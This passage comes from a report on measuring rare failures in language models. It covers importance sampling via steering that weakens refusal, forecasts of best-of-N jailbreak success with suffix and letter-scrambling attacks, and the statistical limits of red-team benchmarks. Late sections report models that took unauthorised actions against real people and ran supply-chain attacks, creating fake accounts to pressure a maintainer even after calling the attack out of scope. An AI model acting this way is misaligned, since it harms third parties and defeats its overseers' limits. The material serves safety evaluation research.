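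The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single run can be far off. If one of the 300 harmless outputs in the example had been harmful with a weight of 0.5, the estimate would have risen almost ninefold. A weight of 0.5 means that the original model produces the text half as often as the modified one, so the modification has done little to make it more common. If a tester's sample misses all harmful texts of this kind, the estimate will be too low, and the tester will be unable to detect the error from the sample.

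The modified model therefore has to fail often while otherwise staying close to the original. Angell and colleagues created it using activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They recorded these numbers for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages as the direction associated with refusing. Weakening that direction makes the model less likely to refuse.

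They used two further techniques to keep the weights from becoming extreme. One mixes the two models' probabilities at each token. The other takes only the opening tokens from the modified model and lets the original finish the answer. The first few words often determine whether the model refuses. Once the original model takes over, the remaining tokens have the same probability under both and cancel out of the ratio. The researchers chose the settings using 10% of the requests and applied them to the rest.

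This method matched estimates from ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. It also worked for flattering the user and for inventing facts, in tests on two models with 20 leading questions for each fault. The reduction in outputs needed was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

The comparison is weak for the smallest probabilities. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary outputs per request, too few to measure probabilities much below one in 10,000, and left out requests with no failures among those outputs. They therefore did not directly check estimates such as Phi-4's five in a trillion.

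The paraphrases mentioned in section 3 provide an indirect check on the estimates. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to pick the riskiest of 25 paraphrases of each request, then drew 100 ordinary outputs for that paraphrase. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the chosen paraphrases. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%. The estimates were therefore good enough to find dangerous wordings, even if their exact values were uncertain.

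Other researchers have tried to avoid building a modified model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), the original model generates all the text, but the software shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from statistical physics and applies it to the model's internal activations.

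These methods depend on a score that recognises the event of interest, and rare outputs can satisfy a score in unexpected ways. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for text with extreme readability scores from a small story-writing model and found that much of it was highly repetitive. Someone measuring rare harms should read a sample of the failures before trusting the estimate.

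### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker may also make many attempts at the same goal. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a method called SABER to forecast the success rate at N attempts from a smaller number of attempts.

Let θ be the probability that one attempt at a given harmful request succeeds. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, which falls quickly as N grows unless θ is very small. For large N, the requests for which every attempt has failed are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. The forecast therefore depends on how many requests have very low success probabilities, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecast depends on the queries with the highest.

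SABER assumes that θ varies from one request to another according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero, the curve is proportional to θ^(α−1), so the share of requests with θ below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α). The full calculation gives

share of requests with no success after N attempts ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. A larger α means that the remaining requests give way faster.

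The most accurate version of SABER doesn't need C. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and estimates α from the counts. The tester then multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α to estimate the share unbroken after N.

In one case, Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with ADV-LLM, a program that adds specially written text to the end of a request. After 100 attempts per request, the attack had succeeded on about 63% of the requests, leaving about 37%. With their fitted α of 0.16, a tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the remainder by 10^(−0.16), or 0.69, which leaves about 25%. The forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts is therefore about 75%, and the measured rate was 75.2%.

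If we instead took each request's observed success rate as its true θ, a request with no successes in 100 attempts would count as unbreakable, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts would stay at 63%.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two graders on 159 harmful requests, with 10,000 real attempts at each. When SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious alternative. It also predicted reasonably well how many attempts an attacker needs. In three cases, breaking 95% of requests took 484, 320 and 223 attempts, and SABER predicted 466, 382 and 197.

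A single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly as well as understate how often they succeed. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than a simple method that scrambles letters and changes capitals, but by 15 attempts the simple method had the higher success rate. A developer choosing safeguards from first-attempt results would have prepared for the attack that was weaker over repeated attempts.

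*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same statistical model to ordinary benchmarks. It fits a Beta distribution to counts of correct answers to predict how many problems a language model will solve within k attempts, and it draws more samples for some problems than for others to improve the estimate. A developer could therefore use one method for both a capability gate and a misuse gate.

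Nine of SABER's 12 main forecasts underestimated the risk, the worst by six percentage points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave correcting it to later work. The Beta distribution failed their statistical test of fit in three of the 12 combinations, though the forecasts for those three remained fairly accurate. The extrapolation also covers only a tenfold increase in attempts.

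Over a longer range, the Beta model has a different problem, because it implies that enough attempts will break any request. Some requests may be unbreakable, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula in which a fixed share of requests can't be broken, so the success rate levels off below 100%. But if a request withstands 100 attempts, a tester can't tell from the results whether it is unbreakable or has a success probability of one in 10,000.

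### Will deployment resemble the test?

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because they drew both from a single pool. They hope that past usage or a small trial release would provide representative queries for a real forecast. Deployment simulation gives some support for this, since changes in users' conversations were not the main source of its largest errors.

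That evidence concerns average failure rates. Forecasts of rare failures are less reliable because they depend on a few extreme queries. Suppose one user in 10,000 belongs to a group that asks unusually dangerous questions. Leaving out this group would hardly change most averages, but the group might account for nearly all the riskiest queries. A sample of 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of including nobody from the group.

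Angell and colleagues' own forecast avoids part of the problem by not extrapolating the tail. They measured failure probabilities for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and used the observed distribution to predict the worst query among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a failure probability no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were accurate, but the random split probably put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, making the new queries unusually similar to the tested ones. The formula also cannot predict failure probabilities higher than any in the test, which are the main reason to forecast.

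Attackers also adapt. After a refusal, a person can try another approach and share what works with others. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' study do neither, and SABER treats attempts as independent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers may make their forecasts inaccurate, and leave the question open. A developer using SABER can partly account for adaptation by testing with a stronger attack program and counting its whole sequence of moves as one attempt. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one attack and may change if either changes.

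### Does the trend continue?

The ten highest scores in any test cover only a tenfold range of n, from the riskiest query to the tenth riskiest. Jones and colleagues extended the line at most a thousandfold beyond that range. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require extending it a millionfold.

They reply that checking a forecast for billions of queries is too expensive, and that the extra distance is small on a logarithmic scale. Their results give this some support. With 1,000 test queries, the average error for 90,000 deployment queries was no larger than for 10,000. But 10,000 to 90,000 is a narrow range, and in a related experiment the method's overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

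A longer extrapolation would be safe if the tail stayed regular, but it may not. The Gumbel family is one of three possibilities, and the researchers' plots of sampled outputs follow the expected line in many cases but not all. Model B from section 1, which always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the others, is an extreme exception. In a test of 1,000 queries, there would be a 90% chance that every query had a failure probability of exactly zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. A real model rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a fault with an unusual trigger could be almost as hard to predict.

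Jones and colleagues suggest testing how well each family fits and attaching a margin of uncertainty to every forecast. A release gate would need that margin, because a forecast of a 1% chance of failure means little if the true chance could plausibly be 20%. SABER already provides confidence intervals, but they cover only the uncertainty in estimating α and are valid only if the Beta distribution is correct.

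### Who can make the measurements?

Importance sampling with activation steering requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors usually don't have. Measuring the probability of a fixed sentence requires token probabilities, which a company may not disclose. SABER needs only counts of successes and failures, so Feng and colleagues could use it on a commercial model such as GPT-4.1-mini.

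Models that reason before answering are harder to measure. The probability of a final answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it, so a single pass is no longer enough to compute it. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their formula by weighting the reasoning and the answer together, and how to simulate a user for longer conversations, but they haven't tested either extension. Each token the modified model generates multiplies the weight by another ratio, so the weights are likely to vary more in long outputs, and the savings could shrink. For agents that use tools, the tester would also have to reproduce how each tool responds.

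Jones and colleagues' broadest answer to these difficulties is to continue forecasting after release. The developer would track the highest failure probability among real queries, refit the line as new ones arrived, and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. This would reduce the errors from unrepresentative queries and long extrapolations, because each new forecast would start from a larger and more recent sample. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could then restrict it before a serious failure occurred, but it couldn't restrict a model whose weights had been published.

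## The case that sampling cannot clear a model of rare, severe harms

A forecast extends the results of a small test by assuming that a trend continues. Without that assumption, a developer has only the test results, and if the failure rate is low enough, no practical number of clean outputs can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. People who take this view would still test models and act on any failures they found. But when the possible harm is rare and catastrophic, they would not accept a clean result as grounds for release and would base the decision on other evidence.

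### Software too reliable to test

Engineers had this argument about aircraft and industrial software more than 30 years ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

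Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which testers removed a program's bugs one at a time. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A developer who retrains a model after each failure and tests it again faces the same difficulty, because each remaining fault is rarer than the ones already fixed.

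The two engineers allowed one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives an input once a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, a million years' worth of inputs would take 16 days to run. But a popular chatbot answers so many queries that a developer can hardly test it faster than people use it. To be 95% confident that the chance of a severe failure in one day's traffic is below 1%, the developer would need to run about 300 days' worth of the same kind of traffic without a severe failure.

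Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. They showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. The same calculation, applied to outputs instead of hours, gives a model with 100,000 clean outputs a 50% chance of producing another 100,000 without a failure, a 9% chance of another million, and a 0.01% chance of another billion. An observer with good reasons to trust the system can start from a more favourable opinion, but then most of the final confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the testing. In one example, someone who can test a system for only a thousand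 hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million, essentially has to believe that before the test begins.

Driverless cars made the problem more widely known in 2016. American roads had about one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a driverless car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

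That calculation judges the car only by the miles it has driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the problem objected that nobody would build a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives at all. The researcher thinks the better question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The objection is fair and applies to AI models too. But the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one.

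### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint from the security company APIsec, applies this reasoning to tests of language models. It compares two hypotheses about a model. In one, the model fails at an unacceptable rate u. In the other, it fails at a lower, acceptable rate s. The chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − u)^n under the first hypothesis and (1 − s)^n under the second, so a clean test multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous kind by

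((1 − u) / (1 − s))^n

This number is the likelihood ratio of the clean result. A value of 1 means that the test has taught the tester nothing.

Suppose a dangerous model produces harmful outputs 1% of the time and a safer one 0.5% of the time. Then 138 clean outputs halve the odds that the model being tested is the dangerous one, and about 457 reduce them to a tenth. If both rates are ten times lower, even 520 clean outputs reduce the odds by only 23%. A tester who started at a 50% chance that the model was dangerous would end at 44%.

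Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. If the unacceptable rate of harm is twice the acceptable one, a clean test of 100,000 independent outputs can halve the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, even a clean test reduces the odds by less than half. Adding up or rescoring the same results cannot raise the ceiling.

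The limit of 1.4 in 100,000 depends on three choices. Replacing the acceptable model with a perfect one, so that s is zero, only halves the limit to 0.7 in 100,000. Requiring a hundredfold rather than a twofold reduction in the odds raises it to about 9 in 100,000. The number of sampled outputs matters most, because the limit is inversely proportional to it. A sample of 100,000 is rather low for a large company, since OpenAI's deployment study collected about 700,000 conversations with one model. With ten million outputs, the limit would be 1.4 in 10 million, but a service that answered a billion queries a day would still have 140 failures a day at that rate.

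There is therefore no single failure rate at which testing stops working. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that even sympathetic readers thought their original paper had set a fixed numerical limit. They had meant to show how much testing each claim requires and let readers judge whether that much was feasible. They also noted that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging results matter more in such tests. For a language model, those doubts concern the simulated environment and the grader.

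Kaur bases the required reduction in the odds that a model is dangerous on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the developer needs a hundredfold reduction. That takes about 914 clean outputs when the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,203 when it is 0.1% and 92,096 when it is 0.01%. Raising the ratio from 100 to a million only triples these numbers. Rarity therefore increases the required sample much more than severity does, although developers can usually tolerate only a very low rate of severe harms.

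Kaur's argument applies only if failures are rarer than the limit. Kaur doesn't claim that this is true of failures such as those involving biological weapons, because their rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. The rate also depends on the scoring rule. A grader that counts partial answers as failures will record more failures, which may make them common enough to measure by testing. The developer would then have a well-measured rate of partial answers, but would have to argue separately about how often they lead to complete ones.

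### When one failure outweighs a clean test

Under Kaur's formula, when failures are common, finding none can be at least as informative as finding one. Critics of safety testing often assume that finding a failure is always more informative. The table shows the odds of elevated risk after a test of 520 prompts, assuming even odds before the test.

| Rates compared | Odds after no failures | Odds after one failure |
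|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the last row, a test with no failures is almost certain under both hypotheses, so it provides almost no evidence for either. A single failure is unlikely under both, but about twice as likely if the model is the dangerous one, so it nearly doubles the odds that it is. In the first row, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts from the dangerous model and between two and three from the safer one. A test with no failures would then be surprising, and strong evidence for the safer model.

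With 520 prompts and a twofold difference, the two results carry equal weight at a rate of about 0.13%. Doubling the number of prompts halves this rate.

Kaur presents the finding as a defence of benchmarks, writing that at a 1% rate a clean result has 1.4 times the evidential weight of one failure. That is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate a single failure is also evidence for the safer model, since the dangerous one would probably have failed more often. A clean result favours the safer model more strongly than one failure favours the dangerous model only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. The comparison doesn't apply to a capability gate, where one verified success may be enough.

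### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur then compared eight widely used test suites with these limits. The table gives figures for four of them. The second column shows each suite's chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as an old one with a 1% failure rate. The last two columns show how often a model with the stated failure rate would complete the suite without a failure.

| Suite and number of prompts | Detects a halving from 1% | Clean result at 1% | Clean result at 0.1% |
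|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 250 | 14.9% | 8% | 78% |
| HarmBench, 400 | 18.7% | 2% | 67% |
| AdvBench, 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset), 2,100 | 59.3% | practically never | 12% |

All four are poor at comparing two models, because an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 3,700 prompts per model. They are better at catching a single bad model. Six of the eight suites have the 298 prompts needed to limit a model with a 1% failure rate to a 5% chance of passing. For a failure rate of 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight has that many.

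The audit is a set of calculations about sample size, since Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite. The failure rates are assumptions based on published estimates. Two of the suites in the table don't try to draw out harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice knowledge test. Kaur acknowledges this and includes them because companies cite all eight in support of the same kind of claim.

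The calculations also treat every prompt as independent, which overstates how much evidence the suites provide. If prompts come in families of 25 and the results within each family have a correlation of 0.1, a suite provides only as much information as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 150 independent ones, barely enough to halve the odds at a 1% failure rate.

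The prompts are also unrepresentative of ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference matters more for forecasting everyday failures than for forecasting misuse, because a good set of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmark prompts with.

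### Getting more evidence from each trial

In both the aircraft argument and the audit, the tester waits for failures to turn up. A skilled attacker searches for them, and Kaur's formula can account for this. The tester replaces the model's failure rates with the chance that the whole procedure finds a failure in a dangerous model and the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model.

Suppose a team of experts would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries and fails, the odds of elevated risk fall ninefold, because (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) is 1/9. If a second independent team also fails, the total reduction is 81-fold. A passive test at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match the first team's ninefold reduction.

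This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that only enormous samples count, but its conditions are hard to meet. If a team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a new model is no evidence about whether that model is dangerous. The developer needs to know both rates. To measure the first, it has to let the team attack a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The second rate is harder to measure because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. If an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the last answer, the 100 prompts count as one trial.

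Skilled search also works better for some dangers than for others. Experts are likely to draw out an ability that a model refuses to use, but they may never find an accidental trigger like Model B's in section 1, which affects one query in 10,000 and has no feature that would help anyone find it.

Importance sampling is another way to get more information from each output. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs with it than with ordinary sampling. If a twentyfold reduction held everywhere, 100,000 outputs would be as informative as two million ordinary ones, and Kaur's limit would fall from 1.4 in 100,000 to about 7 in 10 million. Kaur's impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because it covers only independent outputs drawn at the model's natural failure rate. But importance sampling reduces only the number of outputs needed for a given query, not the number of queries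 a tester has to cover. The modified model can also miss some of the original's failures, as section 5 describes.

Kaur says the most important open question for the theory is how adaptive testing affects very rare harms. The limit would change if someone showed that the number of trials needed could grow more slowly than in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Kaur suspects that models that recognise a test and change their behaviour would make the problem worse, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

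### Bounds that do not come from counting

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities does not need to count failures. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible answers to a query as a tree, in which each token branches into the tokens that might follow it and the model assigns each branch an exact probability. A search program extends the branches that look most likely to lead to harm, based on the probability of the text so far and how closely the model's internal activity matches a pattern associated with harmful answers.

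When the grader marks a partial answer as harmful, the program counts every continuation of it as harmful and adds the probability of the whole branch to a running total. The total can't exceed the true failure probability, because it covers only part of the tree. If the internal pattern is a poor guide, the program finds fewer harmful branches, so the bound is weaker but still valid. If the grader is right, this is a firmer guarantee than a 95% confidence bound.

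The researchers used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4. In one experiment they asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of a bomb. After the program had generated only 1,000 tokens, they could show that the failure probability was at least 6 in 10 million at one temperature setting. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures, so its lower bound was zero and its upper bound about 5%. For a related request to Phi-4, the highest lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion.

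These bounds can show that a model fails too often, but not that it fails rarely enough. The study's upper bounds still come from counting. In principle, a similar search could add up the probabilities of harmless answers instead, but to prove a failure probability below one in a million, it would have to find answers that together make up 99.9999% of the total probability. That is infeasible for all but very short answers, and the proof would cover only one query. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to many queries for future work.

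They also write that the harmful answers they found show the model "cannot be certified for safety". Nearly every language model would fail that standard, for the reason given in section 3, so a lower bound should block a release only if it exceeds a limit set in advance. The graders in the main experiments were also crude. One counted any answer that named one of three software tools as help with hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, even when the answer included a warning that this was illegal.

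### Safety cases

For harms below the limit, Kaur recommends that developers state openly that clean results can't certify the model and list the other evidence they rely on. The usual way to organise such evidence is a safety case, the kind of argument Google DeepMind reviews before releasing a model at a critical capability level. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that the argument must be defensible and apply to a particular deployment context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

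A safety case could also meet OpenAI's proposal, described in section 2, that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. If developers had to do this before training a model, they would have no outputs from it to sample and would have to rely on other kinds of evidence.

An argument is appealing partly because it can break an untestable claim into testable ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 harmful requests, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous answer gets through for one harmful request in a million. Testing them together would take about three million trials without a failure, whereas testing them separately takes about 30,000 for the model and 300 for the filter.

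The calculated rate holds only if the model and the filter fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini discussed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that the programs would fail on different inputs. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independent failures would have implied, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Similarly, a disguised request that fools a model may well fool its filter too. If the filter misses half of the dangerous answers that the model actually gives, one request in 20,000 produces a dangerous answer that gets through, which is 50 times the calculated rate.

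A developer's safety record is limited evidence that its next model will be safe. If a company has released ten models without a catastrophe and has no other evidence, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the eleventh is also safe. The formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but release decisions are hardest when a model can do things its predecessors could not. In their analysis, combining a good record with a long test that finds no failures strengthens the evidence, but not dramatically.

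The main objection to safety cases is that they replace a number with a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers often combined different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. In 2011 they criticised the standard for aircraft software more bluntly. In their paraphrase, it demanded a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted another, insufficient method. Defenders of the standard had argued that it should be left alone because testing for such a low probability was impossible. An AI company could similarly cite the limits of sampling to justify relying on a safety case that is persuasive but also inconclusive.

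An estimate of a model's failure rate can be far too low if it ignores the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose a developer estimates in a safety case that a model fails once in a billion outputs, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The average over the two possibilities is about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's estimate. A developer that reports only the one-in-a-billion figure omits the chance of a mistake, which accounts for nearly all of that average.

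Littlewood and Strigini therefore want engineers to express their confidence in an argument as a probability. Kaur suggests something similar for AI, in which each piece of evidence would have a limit on how much confidence it could support, and a safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than those limits together allowed. Nobody has yet worked out how to calculate the limit for expert opinion or for a study of a model's internal workings, and Kaur is not sure that the idea would work for real safety cases.

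These probabilities would still be judgements, but outsiders could see and dispute them, unlike the holistic assessments in section 2. Sampling also requires judgement in choosing queries and graders. A developer can usually check those choices against more data, whereas a mistaken assumption about a one-in-a-billion event may stay hidden until the event happens. When the evidence can't support the required confidence, Littlewood and Strigini see only a few honest options. The developer can hold the system back or deploy it with openly limited confidence, or society can accept a less demanding requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regard that last choice as a political decision about acceptable risk rather than a technical finding.

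## What a failure found by search shows about a deployed model

Random sampling reveals little about rare harms, so testers also search for them. They write queries meant to provoke a failure, have a program refine those queries, or make many attempts and keep the worst output. People may take a failure found this way as evidence for any of three claims: that the model can produce the harmful output, that someone using the released product could obtain it, or that users will encounter it at some rate. The failure alone rarely supports all three.

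### From one failure to a failure rate

A single verified failure shows that the model can produce the output, at least in the version and with the settings the tester used. Customers may be unable to obtain it if the tester had an advantage they lack. In some of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured how likely a model was to write a key word of a dangerous answer when given the words before it. As they point out, an attacker can exploit this only by writing the opening of the model's reply. If a service doesn't allow that, a high probability shows that the model has learned the information, but not that a user could extract it this way.

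To estimate how often the failure will occur in use, the tester also needs to know how often users send queries like the one that caused it. If such queries make up a share s of all queries and each fails with probability p, they add s × p to the average failure rate. A search measures p for a query chosen because it fails, and gives no information about s. If p is 50%, such queries add 1 in 200 to the average when s is 1%, but only 1 in 2 billion when s is one in a billion. The reweighting described in section 5 can recover a rate from a biased sample only if the tester knows how strongly the search favoured each output, which nobody knows for an attack an expert devised by hand.

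Failures sometimes turn up when nobody is looking for them. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions in total, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters off, took the other two. The incident is strong evidence that such failures can happen in real work, but the 8% failure rate applies only to that challenge and that mix of models.

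A search that finds nothing supports the opposite claims only if the tester knows the search's power, meaning how often it would find the fault in a model that has it (see section 6). A search that misses most faulty models will usually find nothing whether or not the model has the fault. OpenAI added a similar caution to its Astra system card six days after publication, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

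Testers can sometimes predict which of two searches will work better. Jones and colleagues asked whether to spend a fixed budget on attack queries from a cheap model or on fewer from a better one. Their forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts help a tester spend a budget well, but they don't show how much the better search still misses.

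### Two errors of search

Jones and colleagues warn that search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss failures that matter.

A search can find a failure that users almost never trigger. Suppose a service receives 100 million queries a day, and a search program finds an odd sequence of words that makes the model fail 80% of the time. If users type something equivalent once in 10 billion queries, it appears about every 100 days and causes about three failures a year. If ordinary queries fail once in a million, they cause about 100 failures a day. A developer who delayed the release to fix the odd sequence would prevent about three of more than 36,000 failures a year.

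That calculation changes once people know about the sequence. If someone posts it on a forum and 1,000 people try it, about 800 will get a failure. If the failure produces something malicious users would want, how easily they could find or share the query matters more than how often it has arrived by chance.

The opposite error can occur when a search finds nothing. Suppose the program tries a million single messages in English without finding a failure, but the same model fails 2% of the time when it reads a certain kind of instruction in a file halfway through a long task. If one query in 10,000 involves such a file, the failure happens 200 times a day, and another ten million single messages in English would not reveal it. A search can also miss failures when it tries the right kind of input. A program that improves its queries step by step may settle on wording that causes a failure once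 in 10,000 attempts and never reach very different wording that causes one in every ten.

AISI found a real case of this when it investigated its July incident. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target uses. It submitted the code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation. They edited the model's own summary of its work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

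With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. It attacked in three of 25 samples even when the summary also contained a section telling it not to. A tester who only asked the model questions would have concluded that it understood the limits. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

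Search can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The programs that wrote them were told to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says those models' lower scores were expected. Some of Astra's advantage may come from facing attacks designed for its predecessors. Astra might also have learned to resist only one attacker's style, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program that had not produced any of Astra's training data.

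### How auditing tools score many runs

Automated auditing tools search for misconduct on a large scale. With Anthropic's Petri, the tester supplies a short description of a scenario, called a seed. One language model, the auditor, talks to the model under test as the user and invents the results of any tool calls. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for several kinds of misconduct. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour. It reports the average score and the share of runs that a judge model scores at 7 or more out of 10.

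Which of two models looks safer can depend on how their scores are summarised. Suppose a judge scores 100 runs of each model from 1 (harmless) to 10. The first model scores 3 every time, and the second scores 2 in 90 runs and 9 in the other ten. The second model looks slightly safer by average score (2.7 against 3) but less safe by worst score (9 against 3). It also reaches a cut-off of 7 in 10% of runs, which the first model never does.

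For severe misconduct, the share of runs scoring above a cut-off is usually a better measure than the worst score or the average. The worst score tends to rise with the number of runs, and the average tends to hide a few terrible ones. But the share depends on the cut-off, and it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the tester chose the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and the auditor may have adapted its approach during the run.

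A test's realism needs a separate check, because a model may act differently if it notices that its surroundings are fake. AISI's researchers found this problem in early versions of a Petri test for Astra. They gave the auditor tools for details it often got wrong, such as file fingerprints, and told it to regenerate a tool's response when the tested model spotted an error. They also checked each message separately for signs of suspicion, because their tools sometimes missed these when analysing a whole transcript at once.

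### The supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI published the results of that test on 28 September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking challenges modelled on recent incidents. Most began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model had a target on a test network and what appeared to be internet access. Other language models simulated every tool, so the model's actions had no effect outside the test.

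The researchers recorded how far each run went, from investigating an outside party to delivering malicious code. Astra reached the final stage in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article calls these runs completed attacks, but they include runs in which the simulated maintainer rejected the code.

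Each scenario ran five times, which implies about 500 runs for Astra, of which 29.2% is 146. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 25% to 33%. Runs of the same scenario probably resemble one another. In the extreme case where all five always gave the same result, the sample would be equivalent to only 100 runs, and the interval would widen to about 20% to 38%. Even then, Sol's interval would end at about 13%, so chance doesn't explain the difference between the two models. (GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios.)

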